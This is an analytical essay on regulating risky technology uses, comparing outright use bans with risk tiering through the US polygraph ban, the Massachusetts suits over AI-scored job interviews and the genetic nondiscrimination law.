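# Banning uses of AI or grading them by risk: what earlier bans on polygraphs, genetic tests and hiring checks show

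## Two ways to control a dangerous use, and how to judge a ban

A government has two main legal tools for limiting the damage from a technology without giving up all of its uses. A use ban forbids a whole category of use, no matter who does it or how carefully. Risk tiering sorts uses into levels of risk and sets heavier duties for the higher levels. Both are older than AI regulation. The US Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988. Risk-based regulation caught on in Britain in the 1990s, according to Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, when policymakers wanted to lighten what they saw as excessive burdens on industry. The EU's AI Act combines the two tools, banning a short list of uses and sorting the rest into tiers.

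The difference is easiest to see with an employer that wants software to judge whether job applicants are honest. In January 2021 a Massachusetts man named Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply chain job. The application included a video interview recorded on the HireVue platform, with questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" According to court papers summarised by New England Biz Law Update (2024), an AI tool then analysed his facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice. Baker did not get the job. He sued under a state law against lie detectors, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. CVS later reached a tentative settlement, the trade publication HR Dive reported.

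Suppose an employer does want what Baker alleged, a score for each applicant's honesty. A use ban forbids it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 19B*, the law Baker relied on, makes it unlawful to subject an applicant to a lie detector test or even to request one. The employer doesn't have to test or document anything, and only has to put a notice of the ban on every application form. Accuracy is no defence, and neither is the applicant's consent, since the law gives a signed waiver no effect. A first violation carries a fine of $300 to $1,000, a later one can bring 90 days in jail, and an applicant who sues and wins collects at least $500.

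Under risk tiering the answer is yes, with conditions. The EU treats most software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk, meaning that the law permits it but requires testing, documentation and human oversight. According to Fry, the developer identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how likely they are under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, puts the system through a conformity assessment, registers it in an EU database and signs a declaration. The employer then watches for malfunctions and reports serious ones, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Leaving the final decision to a human does not necessarily remove these duties, according to the draft guidelines that Angene (2026) describes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The duties for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement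 that AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains. The EU does ban software that reads applicants' emotions from the face or voice, but a program that scores written answers would fall under the high-risk tier.

The two rules also treat evidence differently. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports a study which found that AI interviews save time and money but cannot tell when candidates exaggerate. Under risk tiering, a developer must repair or disclose that defect, whereas the finding is irrelevant to an employer under a ban. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that risk regulation is biased because regulators usually assume people will adopt the technology despite its harms, so they try to fix the product and seldom ask whether anyone should use it at all. Risk regulation also deals badly with harms that are hard to count, and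 the insult of failing a machine's honesty test is surely one of those.

### What the drafters of a ban have to define

A ban's drafters have to decide which tools, purposes and users it covers and what exemptions to allow. Each decision changes what an employer may still do.

Bans on lie detection differ in which tools they cover. The Massachusetts definition includes any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to detect deception. The federal rules, in *Title 29* of eCFR, the online code of US regulations, cover only machines and exclude paper-and-pencil honesty tests, even when a machine scores them. So a questionnaire that is lawful under the federal ban can be illegal in Boston under state law. New technology makes a list of tools harder to apply. In a 2024 bulletin, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman, 2024), the US Labor Department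 told its field staff that the federal ban covers AI that reads eye movements, voices or micro-expressions for signs of lying. The department later withdrew the bulletin because a new president had revoked the order behind it (U.S. Department of Labor, *Field Assistance Bulletins*), but the federal statute still includes the phrase "any other similar device".

Purpose matters most for software, because software tends to do several jobs. Under a purpose test, the law bans a tool only when someone uses it for a stated aim, not whenever it could serve that aim. In October 2025 a federal judge applied this test to a claim by Mozart Saint Cyr, who had sat a HireVue interview for a job at the bank JPMorgan Chase. In the opinion, excerpted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), the judge gave the example of an employer who gives applicants an IQ test. The employer would probably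 break the law if it believed that people with certain scores are deceitful and gave the test for that reason, even if that belief were silly, but not if it gave the test to measure reasoning. Saint Cyr had shown only that HireVue could serve as a lie detector, and the judge dismissed the claim.

This seems a fair reading of the statute, but it puts the applicant at a disadvantage, because the evidence of a test's purpose is in the employer's files. The federal rules avoid this problem for voice stress analysis, which they count as lie detection whether or not anybody gives an opinion on honesty. That works for a device with a single use. It is hard to see how it would work for a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, which can do many tasks it wasn't sold for, because banning the model would also ban all its other uses.

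The Massachusetts ban covers every employer, public and private, and specifically names police recruits, while the federal ban leaves out federal, state and local government. Massachusetts also has an exemption, meaning a group or purpose to which a ban does not apply, for lie detector tests that police give in criminal investigations. A use ban is defined as applying to "whoever does it", but actual statutes only come close to that.

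People who debate these laws often speak of a "domain carve-out", a field of activity that lawmakers treat differently from the general rule. The term has two opposite meanings, so it is unclear unless the speaker says which one is meant. It can mean that a field is closed to AI, as in the US states that forbid AI to practise therapy. It can also mean that a field is exempt from a ban, as in Massachusetts, where the police, in criminal investigations, may do what employers may not.

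### What employers do instead

After a ban, firms and agencies still have the goal that the banned tool served. An employer that can no longer use polygraphs, for example, still worries about theft. Substitution is what they do instead, and it takes several forms.

The most obvious substitute for a banned tool is another tool. An employer under the federal ban can replace the voice analyser with a written honesty test. In the EU, an employer can switch from analysing faces to analysing text, because the ban on reading emotions at work does not cover software that infers them from written words, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the official guidelines. The employer can also use another signal, meaning a piece of information used to predict something about a person, such as a credit report. The European Commission's examples of recruitment software include a background-check system,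 not labelled an honesty test, that combines job history, social networks, online information and, where the law permits, credit data, and gives the recruiter a label such as "low" or "high risk".

A proxy is a kind of substitute signal, a permitted piece of information that reveals much of what the banned information would have. An employer who may not ask about criminal records can look for unexplained gaps in a work history, which are a less accurate sign of a record.

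Applicants can also volunteer information. If those who would pass a test offer their results unasked, an employer can start to treat silence as a sign of failure, which gives everyone a reason to disclose. A ban on asking does little to prevent this. An employer may also have results from a test that another body gave. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Philip Saliba vs. City of Worcester* (2017), a former Marine had taken a polygraph when he applied to the Connecticut State Police, and he mentioned that application when he later sought a job with Worcester's fire department. The city had the results on file and passed him over in two hiring rounds, partly because of them. In the second round he was the only applicant with a polygraph in his file. The judges found no violation because the state statute forbids an employer to subject people to a test or request that they take one, and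 Worcester had done neither. Federal law also forbids *using* the results, but it exempts city governments, so neither law gave Saliba a remedy.

The easiest way for a banned use to continue is under a new label. In response to the JPMorgan ruling, the law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers to check their vendors' marketing for phrases such as "honesty scoring" and "deception detection", avoid vendors who promise such things and ask existing suppliers to change the wording. It also advised them to tie scores to real job skills, which may well improve the product. But under a purpose test the marketing language is itself evidence of purpose, so an employer can reduce its legal risk without any change to the software.

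Substitutes do not hurt everyone equally, partly because of statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of their group when information about the person is missing. An employer who cannot check one applicant's honesty may fall back on a belief, true or false, about people of that age or from that neighbourhood. This can happen without hostility, and a ban can cause it by removing the information that would have set the applicant apart.

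Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group, whether or not the harm is intended. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, asked California to investigate a hiring test that has applicants match faces to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and so may screen out autistic people who could do the job. US civil rights law allows suits over such effects, though the federal government has become less supportive of them. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion calling the federal guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds only the agency that asked for it and changes no statute. But if that agency stops policing tests that look neutral, the substitutes for a banned tool will face less scrutiny.

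### Counting the gains and losses

All of this fits in one line of arithmetic:

*net effect of a ban = harm removed − benefit lost − net harm done by substitutes*

The net harm of the substitutes is the harm they do minus the benefit they bring. Suppose employers use an honesty tool 1,000 times a year. In 30% of those uses, it does 10 units of harm, for example by labelling an honest person a liar. The other 700 uses each bring 2 units of benefit through better hiring. These numbers are invented, and any unit works if harm and benefit share it. Without a ban, the harm is 300 × 10 = 3,000 and the benefit is 700 × 2 = 1,400, so the harm exceeds the benefit by 1,600.

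If a ban ends all 1,000 uses and nobody replaces them, society gains 1,600. If 60% of users move to a substitute with half the harm and half the benefit, the substitute does a net harm of 480 (60% × (1,500 − 700)), and the gain shrinks to 1,120. If the substitute instead does twice the harm of the original use for the same benefit, its net harm is 2,760 (60% × (6,000 − 1,400)), and the ban leaves society worse off by 1,160.

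| What users do after the ban | Harm removed | Benefit lost | Net harm from substitutes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody substitutes | 3,000 | 1,400 | 0 | +1,600 |
| 60% switch; half the harm, half the benefit | 3,000 | 1,400 | 480 | +1,120 |
| 60% switch; twice the harm, same benefit | 3,000 | 1,400 | 2,760 | −1,160 |

The result is more fragile than the first row suggests. If 60% of users switch and the benefit is unchanged, a substitute about 36% more harmful than the original cancels the whole gain. If the substitute is twice as harmful, the gain disappears when only 35% of users switch. The result also depends on the benefit column. Even if nobody switches, this ban does more good than harm only if more than one use in six is harmful.

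The calculation is also only right if the people who switch are a fair sample of all users, which I doubt is often true. Careless or determined employers are probably the most likely to look for a way round the ban. If the 600 who switch account for all 300 harmful uses, the milder substitute leaves a gain of 400, not 1,120.

### Evidence that can tell the outcomes apart

In all three rows of the table, the number of banned uses falls from 1,000 to zero. A regulator who counts only violations would report the same success each time, but would be right in only two of the three cases. Comparing use before and after a ban is the natural place to start, but the count has to include likely substitutes and begin before the law takes effect.

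Even then, use may have been falling anyway, so it helps to compare places with and without the ban. If use drops from 1,000 to 100 in a state with a ban and from 1,000 to 700 in a similar state without one, a sensible estimate is that the ban caused 600 of the 900-use drop. This estimate is too high if employers move the practice across the border, because that raises use in the comparison state. Massachusetts lawmakers evidently saw that employers could do this, and in 1985 they extended their ban to tests outside the state.

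The most important evidence is what happened to the people the ban was meant to protect, and it is also the hardest to get. Researchers need to know whether honest applicants who would have failed the test were hired more often, and whether anyone else was hired less. Only outcomes of this kind distinguish the second row from the third, and an average over all applicants can hide a loss to one group if another group gained. A ban that depends on the employer's purpose is even harder to study, because two employers can run the same interview software, one lawfully and one not, and a researcher who counts installations cannot tell them apart.

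## The 1988 US ban on lie detectors at work

President Ronald Reagan signed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act on 27 June 1988, and it took effect that December. It barred most private employers from using lie detectors, then a common hiring tool, but still allowed written honesty tests, which were cheaper and had the same aim. That makes it a good first case for studying whether employers replace a banned tool with a legal one. A broader Massachusetts law has since let applicants ask judges whether software that scores job interviews is also a lie detector.

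### Why Congress banned the polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure, pulse and the skin's electrical response while an examiner asks questions. It measures stress, and the examiner has to infer whether the stress comes from lying or from fear, anger or nervousness. By 1987 American examiners were giving more than 2 million tests a year, three times as many as a decade before. That estimate came from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the research agency that advised Congress, and *To Catch a Thief*, a 1991 law review article by Hanson, quotes it from the House report on the bill. Private businesses gave 90% of the tests, and about three-quarters of those were for job applicants, or roughly 1.4 million a year.

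Employers wanted the tests because of staff theft, although nobody knew how much was being stolen. One study from the 1970s put the cost at $5 billion to $10 billion a year, and a 1988 estimate was $15 billion to $25 billion. Ernest Dubester, a lobbyist for the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, told senators that such figures seemed to depend on the motives of whoever produced them.

The case against the polygraph was stronger. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research for Congress in 1983. In a later report, *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), its staff wrote that nobody had ever shown the polygraph to be valid enough for selecting personnel. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989) mentions studies that put the chance of error at 10%. Even at that rate, the test can fail more honest people than thieves when most applicants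 are honest. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are thieves and the test is wrong about a tenth of each group, it flags 45 thieves and 95 honest people, so about two-thirds of those who fail are honest.

Private industry opposed the bill, as did the Justice Department, which thought the matter belonged to the states. The American Polygraph Association proposed strict standards for training and testing examiners instead. Congress could therefore forbid the tests or impose duties on the people who gave them, and it did some of each.

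### What the Act forbids and whom it exempts

An employer may not require, request, suggest or cause a worker or applicant to take a lie detector test. It also may not use, accept or ask about the results, or punish anyone for refusing a test, failing it or complaining about it. The regulations in eCFR interpret these rules broadly. An employer breaks the law by leaving an unconnected polygraph in the interview room, or by hinting that someone might switch it on, because a bluff can also draw out confessions. An employer who reports a theft may let the police test a suspect on its premises during working hours, but it may not pay for the test or receive the results. If a worker quits to avoid a test, the employer may not retaliate with a bad reference.

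Government at every level is exempt, and the federal government may also test contractors' staff who do intelligence work. Among private employers, armoured-car, alarm and guard companies may test certain applicants, and drug companies may test applicants who would have direct access to controlled substances. Other employers may test a current worker only while investigating a specific loss, and only if the worker had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects them.

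These exempt private employers have duties much like those the polygraph association wanted for everyone. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), the examiner needs a licence where the state requires one, and at least $50,000 in bond or liability insurance. The person tested receives written notice of their rights and can refuse or stop the test at any time. In an investigation, the employer must explain before the test which incident it is looking into and why it suspects this worker. Cross adds that an employer cannot fire or reject someone solely because of the result.

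Critics called this a double standard. Hanson quotes a 1989 article by Yvonne Koontz Senig, who argued that Congress implicitly accepted the polygraph as reliable by permitting it anywhere. This is a good objection to the exemption for guard companies, since a machine that cannot pick out dishonest cashiers will not do better with security guards. It is weaker against the exemption for investigations, where the employer has already done most of the narrowing down by other means. If half the suspects in a theft are guilty, the same 10% error rate means that nine in ten of those who fail are guilty.

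The Labor Department can fine employers who break the Act and ask a court to stop a violation. Workers and applicants can sue within three years for a job, a promotion or lost pay. Employers must also display a notice of these rights where staff and applicants will see it. The department's fact sheet gives no count of cases or fines, so the best evidence of compliance is indirect. Cross expected the Act to eliminate 85% of all polygraph tests, and Hanson wrote three years after its passage that private testing had been "all but eliminated". Neither counted tests after the ban. Wide compliance still seems likely, because an applicant would almost certainly notice being tested, and an outside examiner is another potential witness.

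### A definition built around machines

Under the regulations, a lie detector is a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or a similar mechanical or electrical device used to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty" of a person. Even a polygraph therefore counts only when used for this purpose, and a machine that records a hospital patient's pulse and breathing is not a lie detector. The drafters seem to have seen that employers could exploit this. The rule against bluffing covers an employer who connects a worker to a polygraph with no intention of reading the result, and the rule on voice stress analysis covers one who measures stress but claims not to be assessing honesty.

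The regulations do not count drug and alcohol tests, handwriting analysis, or "written or oral" honesty tests as lie detectors. If an AI program scores the transcript of a spoken interview for honesty, the employer can therefore argue that this is an oral honesty test, which is lawful. If a program measures stress in the recording of the same interview, it is a lie detector even if nobody asked about honesty. A model that processes the audio directly might be using the words, the voice or both, and a court would need to find out which produced the score.

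Another oddity is that the private exemptions cover only polygraphs, so a guard company may test applicants with a polygraph but not with a voice stress analyser. If an AI tool counts as a "similar device", the company may not use that either, even if it proves more accurate than the polygraph.

### The written tests that took over

An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to predict whether an applicant will steal or misbehave at work. Overt tests include direct questions about theft, such as whether taking small items home is stealing. Other tests have a disguised purpose and include questions about how often the applicant blushes or makes the bed.

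Polygraph examiners developed many of these tests. Hanson traces them back to John Reid, an examiner who wrote the Reid Report in the late 1940s and first checked it against the polygraph. When state legislatures began to restrict the polygraph, examiners wrote more such tests for use in those states. Some examiners were therefore already supplying a replacement for the polygraph well before Congress acted.

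Written tests were also much cheaper, at $6 to $15 each against $40 to $50 for a polygraph examination. The OTA report estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses were using written tests by 1990. Hanson cites an estimate of 5 million tests a year in an industry worth $30 million, with three firms holding 70% of the market. According to Cross, employers also tried more background and reference checks, and pre-recorded telephone interviews, which seem like an early form of the video interviews now in dispute.

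The leading honesty tests were the Personnel Selection Inventory, the Reid Report and the Stanton Survey. Hanson found that the words "honesty", "integrity" and even "test" rarely appeared in test titles. Publishers advised employers to use a neutral word such as "questionnaire" with applicants, partly to lower the risk of lawsuits. Lawyers now give similar advice about AI vendors when they recommend dropping phrases like "honesty scoring".

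Extending the ban to integrity tests would have been difficult because they were hard to define. OTA's staff reported that publishers disagreed about which of their own products were integrity tests, and the staff doubted that a simple definition could distinguish them. Some questions closely resembled those on ordinary personality tests. Publishers were also widening their claims from theft to "counterproductivity", which includes lateness, absence and abuse of sick leave. Congress could identify a polygraph by what it records from the body, but questionnaires and most software have no comparable distinguishing feature.

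### Did the ban cause the boom?

OTA wrote only that it was "widely believed" that the ban had renewed interest in written tests. This is plausible, since employers had lost one tool and publishers had another ready to sell, but the dates alone do not prove it.

There is no figure from before the ban to compare with the 5,000 to 6,000 businesses. The estimate appeared in a 1989 guide to the tests, and the ban took effect only in the last days of 1988, so many of those businesses may already have been customers before it. Research on the tests was also growing before the ban could have had much effect. In 1984, reviewers found seven studies that checked scores against outcomes such as absence or turnover, excluding comparisons with the polygraph. By 1989, the same search found 24.

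Employers had other reasons to buy integrity tests. Some feared "negligent hiring" suits, in which a victim claims that the employer should have screened out a dangerous worker, and hoped a test would show they had taken care. OTA noted that most such suits involve violence, which few integrity tests claim to predict, but the fear of being sued may still have helped sell the tests. They also cost a third as much as a polygraph or less, so they would probably have taken customers from it even without the ban.

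The state laws offer a better way to separate these causes. The 1988 Act changed little for employers in states that had already banned the polygraph, but a great deal for those elsewhere. If the Act caused the boom in written tests, their use should have risen faster in states without an earlier ban. If it rose at the same speed everywhere, price or fear of lawsuits is the likelier cause. Based on the existing evidence, the ban probably sped up a change that had already started, but nobody measured by how much.

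### Were the written tests less harmful?

OTA concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the publishers' claims about the tests' accuracy. It found five studies in which employers gave applicants a test, hired them regardless of score, and then recorded who was caught stealing or, in some studies, dismissed for dishonesty or disciplined for mishandling money. Test publishers ran all five, in grocery, department and convenience stores. The table gives the results.

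| People tested | Failed the test | Caught, among those who failed | Caught, among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,790 | 2,220 | 75 (3.4%) | 16 (1.0%) |
| 801 | 329 | 11 (3.3%) | 10 (2.1%) |
| 527 | 354 | 28 (7.9%) | 5 (2.9%) |
| 479 | 238 | 16 (6.7%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 61 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) | 3 (6.0%) |

The tests had some predictive value. Across the five studies, employers caught about 4% of the people who failed and about 1.4% of those who passed. But depending on the study, between 73% and 97% of those who failed were never caught at anything. In the largest study, an employer that rejected everyone who failed would have turned away 2,220 people to avoid 75 known thieves. Rejecting the same number at random would have avoided about 53, so the test would have screened out about 22 more known thieves than chance.

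Publishers replied that most theft goes undetected, so many of the people who failed and were never caught may have been thieves. This is a fair point. In a survey of retail workers that OTA cites, 35% admitted to some kind of theft, mostly misuse of the staff discount. But even if 35% of people in the largest study were thieves, and the uncaught ones scored like the caught ones, about half of those who failed would still be honest. OTA warned that the second assumption may be wrong in either direction, because the best liars may also be the best at avoiding detection.

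Studies of broader misbehaviour gave somewhat better results. Nearly all the correlations between scores and outcomes such as absence or dismissal were weak, falling between 0.16 and 0.35. In two studies, 22% and 29% of workers with no recorded misbehaviour failed the test. The outcome measures were crude, since people lose jobs for many reasons besides dishonesty.

Such figures can easily mislead. After one retailer switched from polygraphs to written tests, its stock losses fell most in the first two months. Reviewers pointed out that hardly any of the staff could have been replaced in that time, so better hiring was not the explanation. Perhaps staff took the new test as a sign that managers were watching.

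*Integrity Testing* (Jones, Arnold and Harris, 1990) responded for the publishers' side in a security trade magazine. It called the OTA report misleading and complained that the report overlooked most of the research, underestimated the cost of theft and held integrity tests to a higher standard than other hiring tests. Jones was a vice president at London House, the largest publisher. The complaint about overlooked research is hard to accept, because publishers had given OTA many unpublished studies on condition that it did not cite them. The article also wrongly said that OTA had found no better alternative to the tests. OTA quoted one psychologist who held that view and another who rejected the research behind it, and its staff concluded that there were too few comparisons to tell.

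The complaint about a double standard is stronger. Interviews and references also reject good people, and nobody was asking Congress to examine those. OTA replied that wrongly labeling someone dishonest is worse than wrongly labeling them weak at arithmetic, because no job calls for dishonesty and practice does not cure it. Unreliable interviewers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a test that gives the same person the same score each time can shut an honest applicant out of one job after another. Failure rates in the research ran from 30% to 60%, so this could affect many people even if most employers treated the score as one factor among several.

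Whether written tests did less harm than the polygraphs they replaced depends on which harms one counts. Applicants no longer had to answer a stranger's questions about their past while wired to a machine, which was a clear gain for people who found that degrading. Written tests could also be intrusive, but they were shorter and less frightening. But applicants who failed one usually never learned the result. The Act's protections for people taking lawful polygraph tests, such as the right to stop and the limits on passing results to others, did not extend to written tests, and OTA found no regulation of them.

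The ban's net effect on applicants also depends on how many written tests it caused. It removed up to 1.4 million screening polygraphs a year, and by 1990 employers were giving some 5 million written tests a year. If the ban caused half of those tests, applicants were better off only if a written test did less than about 56% of the harm of a polygraph. If it caused all of them, the threshold falls to 28%. If it caused only a million, applicants were better off even if a written test was somewhat more harmful than a polygraph. These figures leave out any benefit to employers from either tool. A milder but much cheaper substitute can therefore cancel the gain from a ban, but nobody can say whether this one did without knowing how many of the tests the ban caused.

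### Massachusetts and the scored interview

Unlike the federal law, the Massachusetts statute includes written examinations in its definition of a lie detector. It also covers tools that purport to help detect deception, so an employer cannot avoid the statute by showing that its tool does not work. In every case, though, the tool must have a link to honesty. Fisher Phillips notes that Massachusetts courts had already held that psychological questionnaires are not lie detectors unless the employer uses them to detect lies.

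For years the state's ban produced little litigation over software, until Brendan Baker sued CVS. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) argued that HireVue itself had linked its video interviews to honesty. It quoted HireVue's marketing, which told employers that the interviews could "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers", and a HireVue patent that listed honesty and integrity among the qualities an interview might assess. According to the complaint, HireVue sent recordings to Affectiva, a company whose software tracks expressions such as fear, contempt and smirks. Baker had to tie this analysis to honesty, whereas the EU now bans employers from reading emotions this way whether or not they are trying to detect lies.

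The February 2024 ruling in Baker's favour was narrower than its reputation. CVS had attacked his claim that its application form lacked the notice of the ban, which Massachusetts has required since 1986. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, Judge Patti Saris accepted that the notice would not have told Baker that HireVue was a lie detector, but would have "primed him to view the interview more critically". She also held that applicants can sue over a missing notice. She did not decide whether a scored video interview is a lie detector, and the case settled that July without an answer.

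The notice claim appealed to lawyers because it requires no proof of how the software works. The statute also allows class actions and sets minimum damages of $500 per person, so a class of 10,000 applicants could claim at least $5 million. Jones Day's *Increase in Class Actions Alleging Violations of Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute* (2024) describes two new suits that Baker's law firm filed within two months of the settlement. By late 2025 Fisher Phillips had counted dozens of class actions against employers including retailers, drinks companies, defence contractors and hotels.

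Most rulings since then have depended on purpose, which is why Judge Brian Murphy dismissed Mozart Saint Cyr's lie detector claim against JPMorgan Chase in October 2025. He sent Saint Cyr's notice claim to state court. Federal courts hear only people with a concrete injury, and without a lie detector Saint Cyr had none, but the state court does not require one. An employer can therefore defeat a claim about its software and still face a suit over a sentence missing from its form.

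Two rulings in February 2026 went in opposite directions. In one, the judge dismissed an applicant's suit against AT&T over an online job assessment that told people to answer honestly, and rejected the idea that such an instruction amounts to a lie detector test (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*). This seems right, since otherwise almost any form with a declaration of truth would be illegal.

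Less than two weeks later, Judge William Young let Justin Korn's suit against Amazon go ahead. Korn had taken Amazon's online Workstyle Assessment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026), the complaint quotes Amazon as saying that it uses the tool to spot "suspicious behavior" such as plagiarism, fabrication and outside help, and that the findings can affect later applications. Young ruled only that Korn's claim is plausible enough to proceed.

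The Amazon and JPMorgan cases differ largely in who described the tool. Saint Cyr could point to what HireVue was able to do, while Korn had Amazon's own account of what it was looking for. But Amazon was apparently looking for people who cheat on the assessment, which is different from asking whether an applicant would steal from a warehouse. If catching cheats makes an assessment a lie detector, the law could cover many ordinary online tests, including ones that check whether applicants wrote their own answers. *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*, a post on the employment-law blog The Employer Handbook, warned employers about any assessment that touches on honesty, authenticity or the consistency of a person's answers.

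The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, may settle some of this. It listed Saint Cyr's appeal for 28 July (First Circuit, 2026), and the judges who heard it appeared doubtful that JPMorgan's tool was the kind of test the statute bans, according to *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law* (Cullen, 2026). If the bank wins, the ban would still apply to any employer that says it is looking for liars, but would do little about one that buys the same software and asks for a score on "conscientiousness".

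All four applicants sued under the state statute. The federal Act would have been harder for them to use, because an employer can argue that a scored questionnaire is a written honesty test and a scored interview is an oral honesty test, and the federal rules permit both.

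## Bans on using genetic information in jobs and insurance

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids health insurers and employers to judge people by their genes. Congress had banned the workplace polygraph twenty years earlier, but only after it had become a common hiring tool. The law review article *Preempting Discrimination* describes GINA as the first pre-emptive anti-discrimination statute in American history, because there was little evidence that genetic discrimination was happening on a significant scale. GINA is therefore a good case for asking whether a ban is easier when it comes early. Life insurance is a useful comparison because GINA does not cover it, and Britain, Canada and Australia have each restricted life insurers in a different way.

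### What the 2008 Act forbids

The Act's definition of genetic information covers a person's own genetic tests, those of family members, and any disease that has appeared in family members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015). It also covers requests for genetic services and participation in genetic research, but not a person's sex or age.

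The Act covers family history because it is a good proxy for genetic risk. A child of someone with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene, so an employer could learn a great deal without any test by asking how an applicant's parents died. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment half of the Act, gives much the same reason in a history of its work, explaining that people often use family history to judge whether someone is likely to fall ill (EEOC, 2025).

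GINA bars health insurers from refusing cover or setting premiums on the basis of genetic information. Since 1996, federal law had already stopped group health plans from charging one member more than another because of their genes, but insurers could still use genetic information to price individual policies or to charge a whole group more. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped insurers from pricing most individual policies on health, so GINA's own effect on health insurance is now almost impossible to measure.

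An employer may not use genetic information in hiring, firing, pay or promotion, and may not "request, require, or purchase" it. The ban on use matters because an employer can receive information without asking for it, as Worcester's fire department did with an old polygraph result that it held against an applicant. *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* (Areheart and Roberts, 2019) describes a worker named Williams who had told three colleagues that cancer ran in his family. His employer broke no rule by learning this, but would have if it had asked him.

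The Act has several exemptions. Employers may monitor workers' genes for damage from toxic substances, and they may collect genetic information through voluntary wellness programmes. In general, a programme is voluntary only if workers face no reward or penalty for handing over genetic information, and the employer may see only aggregate results, according to *Voluntary workplace genomic testing*.

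### What the Act leaves out

The medical review *Cancer Genetic Predisposition and Clinical Applications* lists the main gaps in GINA, which does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance, employers with fewer than 15 staff, or the armed forces. A healthy woman who learns she carries a breast cancer gene therefore keeps her health insurance and her job at a large firm, but a life insurer can turn her down.

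The Act also does not protect people from decisions based on a disease they already have, though the line can be hard to draw. Areheart and Roberts describe a firefighter in Naples, Florida, who had heart disease and a family history of it. The city refused him workers' compensation, and he alleged that it did so because of his family history. The city argued that someone already ill could not use GINA. The court disagreed, because an employer may not hold family history against anyone, sick or well.

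*Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* (Park, Baruch and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a worker who could lack protection under both GINA and disability law. Charlie works in a chemical factory and has mild breathlessness. A polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic risks, shows that he is unusually likely to develop a scarring disease of the lungs. He tells his employer and asks for work away from the fumes. GINA does not oblige the employer to agree, and disability law probably does not either, because his symptoms are too mild. If the employer fires him, he has a GINA claim only if he can show that the reason was the score, not his symptoms or his work.

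Section 208 of GINA rules out disparate-impact claims, so a worker cannot use the Act to challenge a neutral rule that happens to screen out people with a particular gene. The retailer Dollar General, for example, withdrew job offers from warehouse applicants whose blood pressure exceeded 160/100. High blood pressure runs in families, but the EEOC challenged that rule under disability law. It used GINA to challenge a different practice, the company's questions about relatives' cancer, diabetes and heart disease during a medical exam.

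### Few complaints, and three explanations

To enforce GINA, a worker starts by filing a charge, or formal complaint, with the EEOC, but very few do. The figures below combine the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* with its later history.

| Fiscal year | Charges citing GINA | All charges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 201 | 99,922 | 0.20% |
| 2016 | 238 | 91,503 | 0.26% |
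| 2017 | 206 | 84,254 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 76,418 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |
| 2023 | 361 | 81,055 | 0.45% |

In 2023 the EEOC received 29,160 charges about disability, roughly 80 times as many as it received under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA). GINA charges doubled in 2020, while the total number of charges fell. The pandemic may explain the rise, because some employers began asking about illness in workers' households, but that is a guess.

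Between 2016 and 2020 the EEOC closed 1,350 GINA charges, and about a fifth ended in the worker's favour or with a finding that the complaint had merit. GINA charges brought in about $2.8 million, out of $1.7 billion for charges of all kinds. The agency rarely sues under GINA. The case it filed in 2024 was its first in several years, according to the law firm review by DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues (2024).

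One explanation is that the ban deters employers. Another is that employers never had much interest in their workers' genes, so there was little to deter. Employers may also break the law often without anyone noticing.

Employers' lack of interest is the best explanation for the scarcity of cases over genetic tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that there were few before 2008, and that the EEOC had brought just one, under disability law, which it settled. Areheart and Roberts searched the federal courts for the Act's first ten years and found 48 plausible cases. According to a review of their article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, they "uncovered no cases alleging discrimination based on genetic-test results". Taking blood or saliva for such a test would be about as conspicuous as giving applicants a polygraph, so at least a few cases should have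 surfaced if the practice were common.

GINA may still have deterred some employers. Testing became much cheaper after 2008, and employers who help pay for health insurance have a reason to avoid staff with high medical costs. American life insurers, which GINA does not bind, do act on test results. Cherny, Jurgensmeyer Langas and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients*, surveyed 121 counsellors who advise patients on inherited heart disease. Of the 89 in the United States, 19 had had a patient refused life insurance because of a genetic test. But a life insurer has far more to gain from the information than an employer does, so the contrast is only weak evidence that GINA deterred employers.

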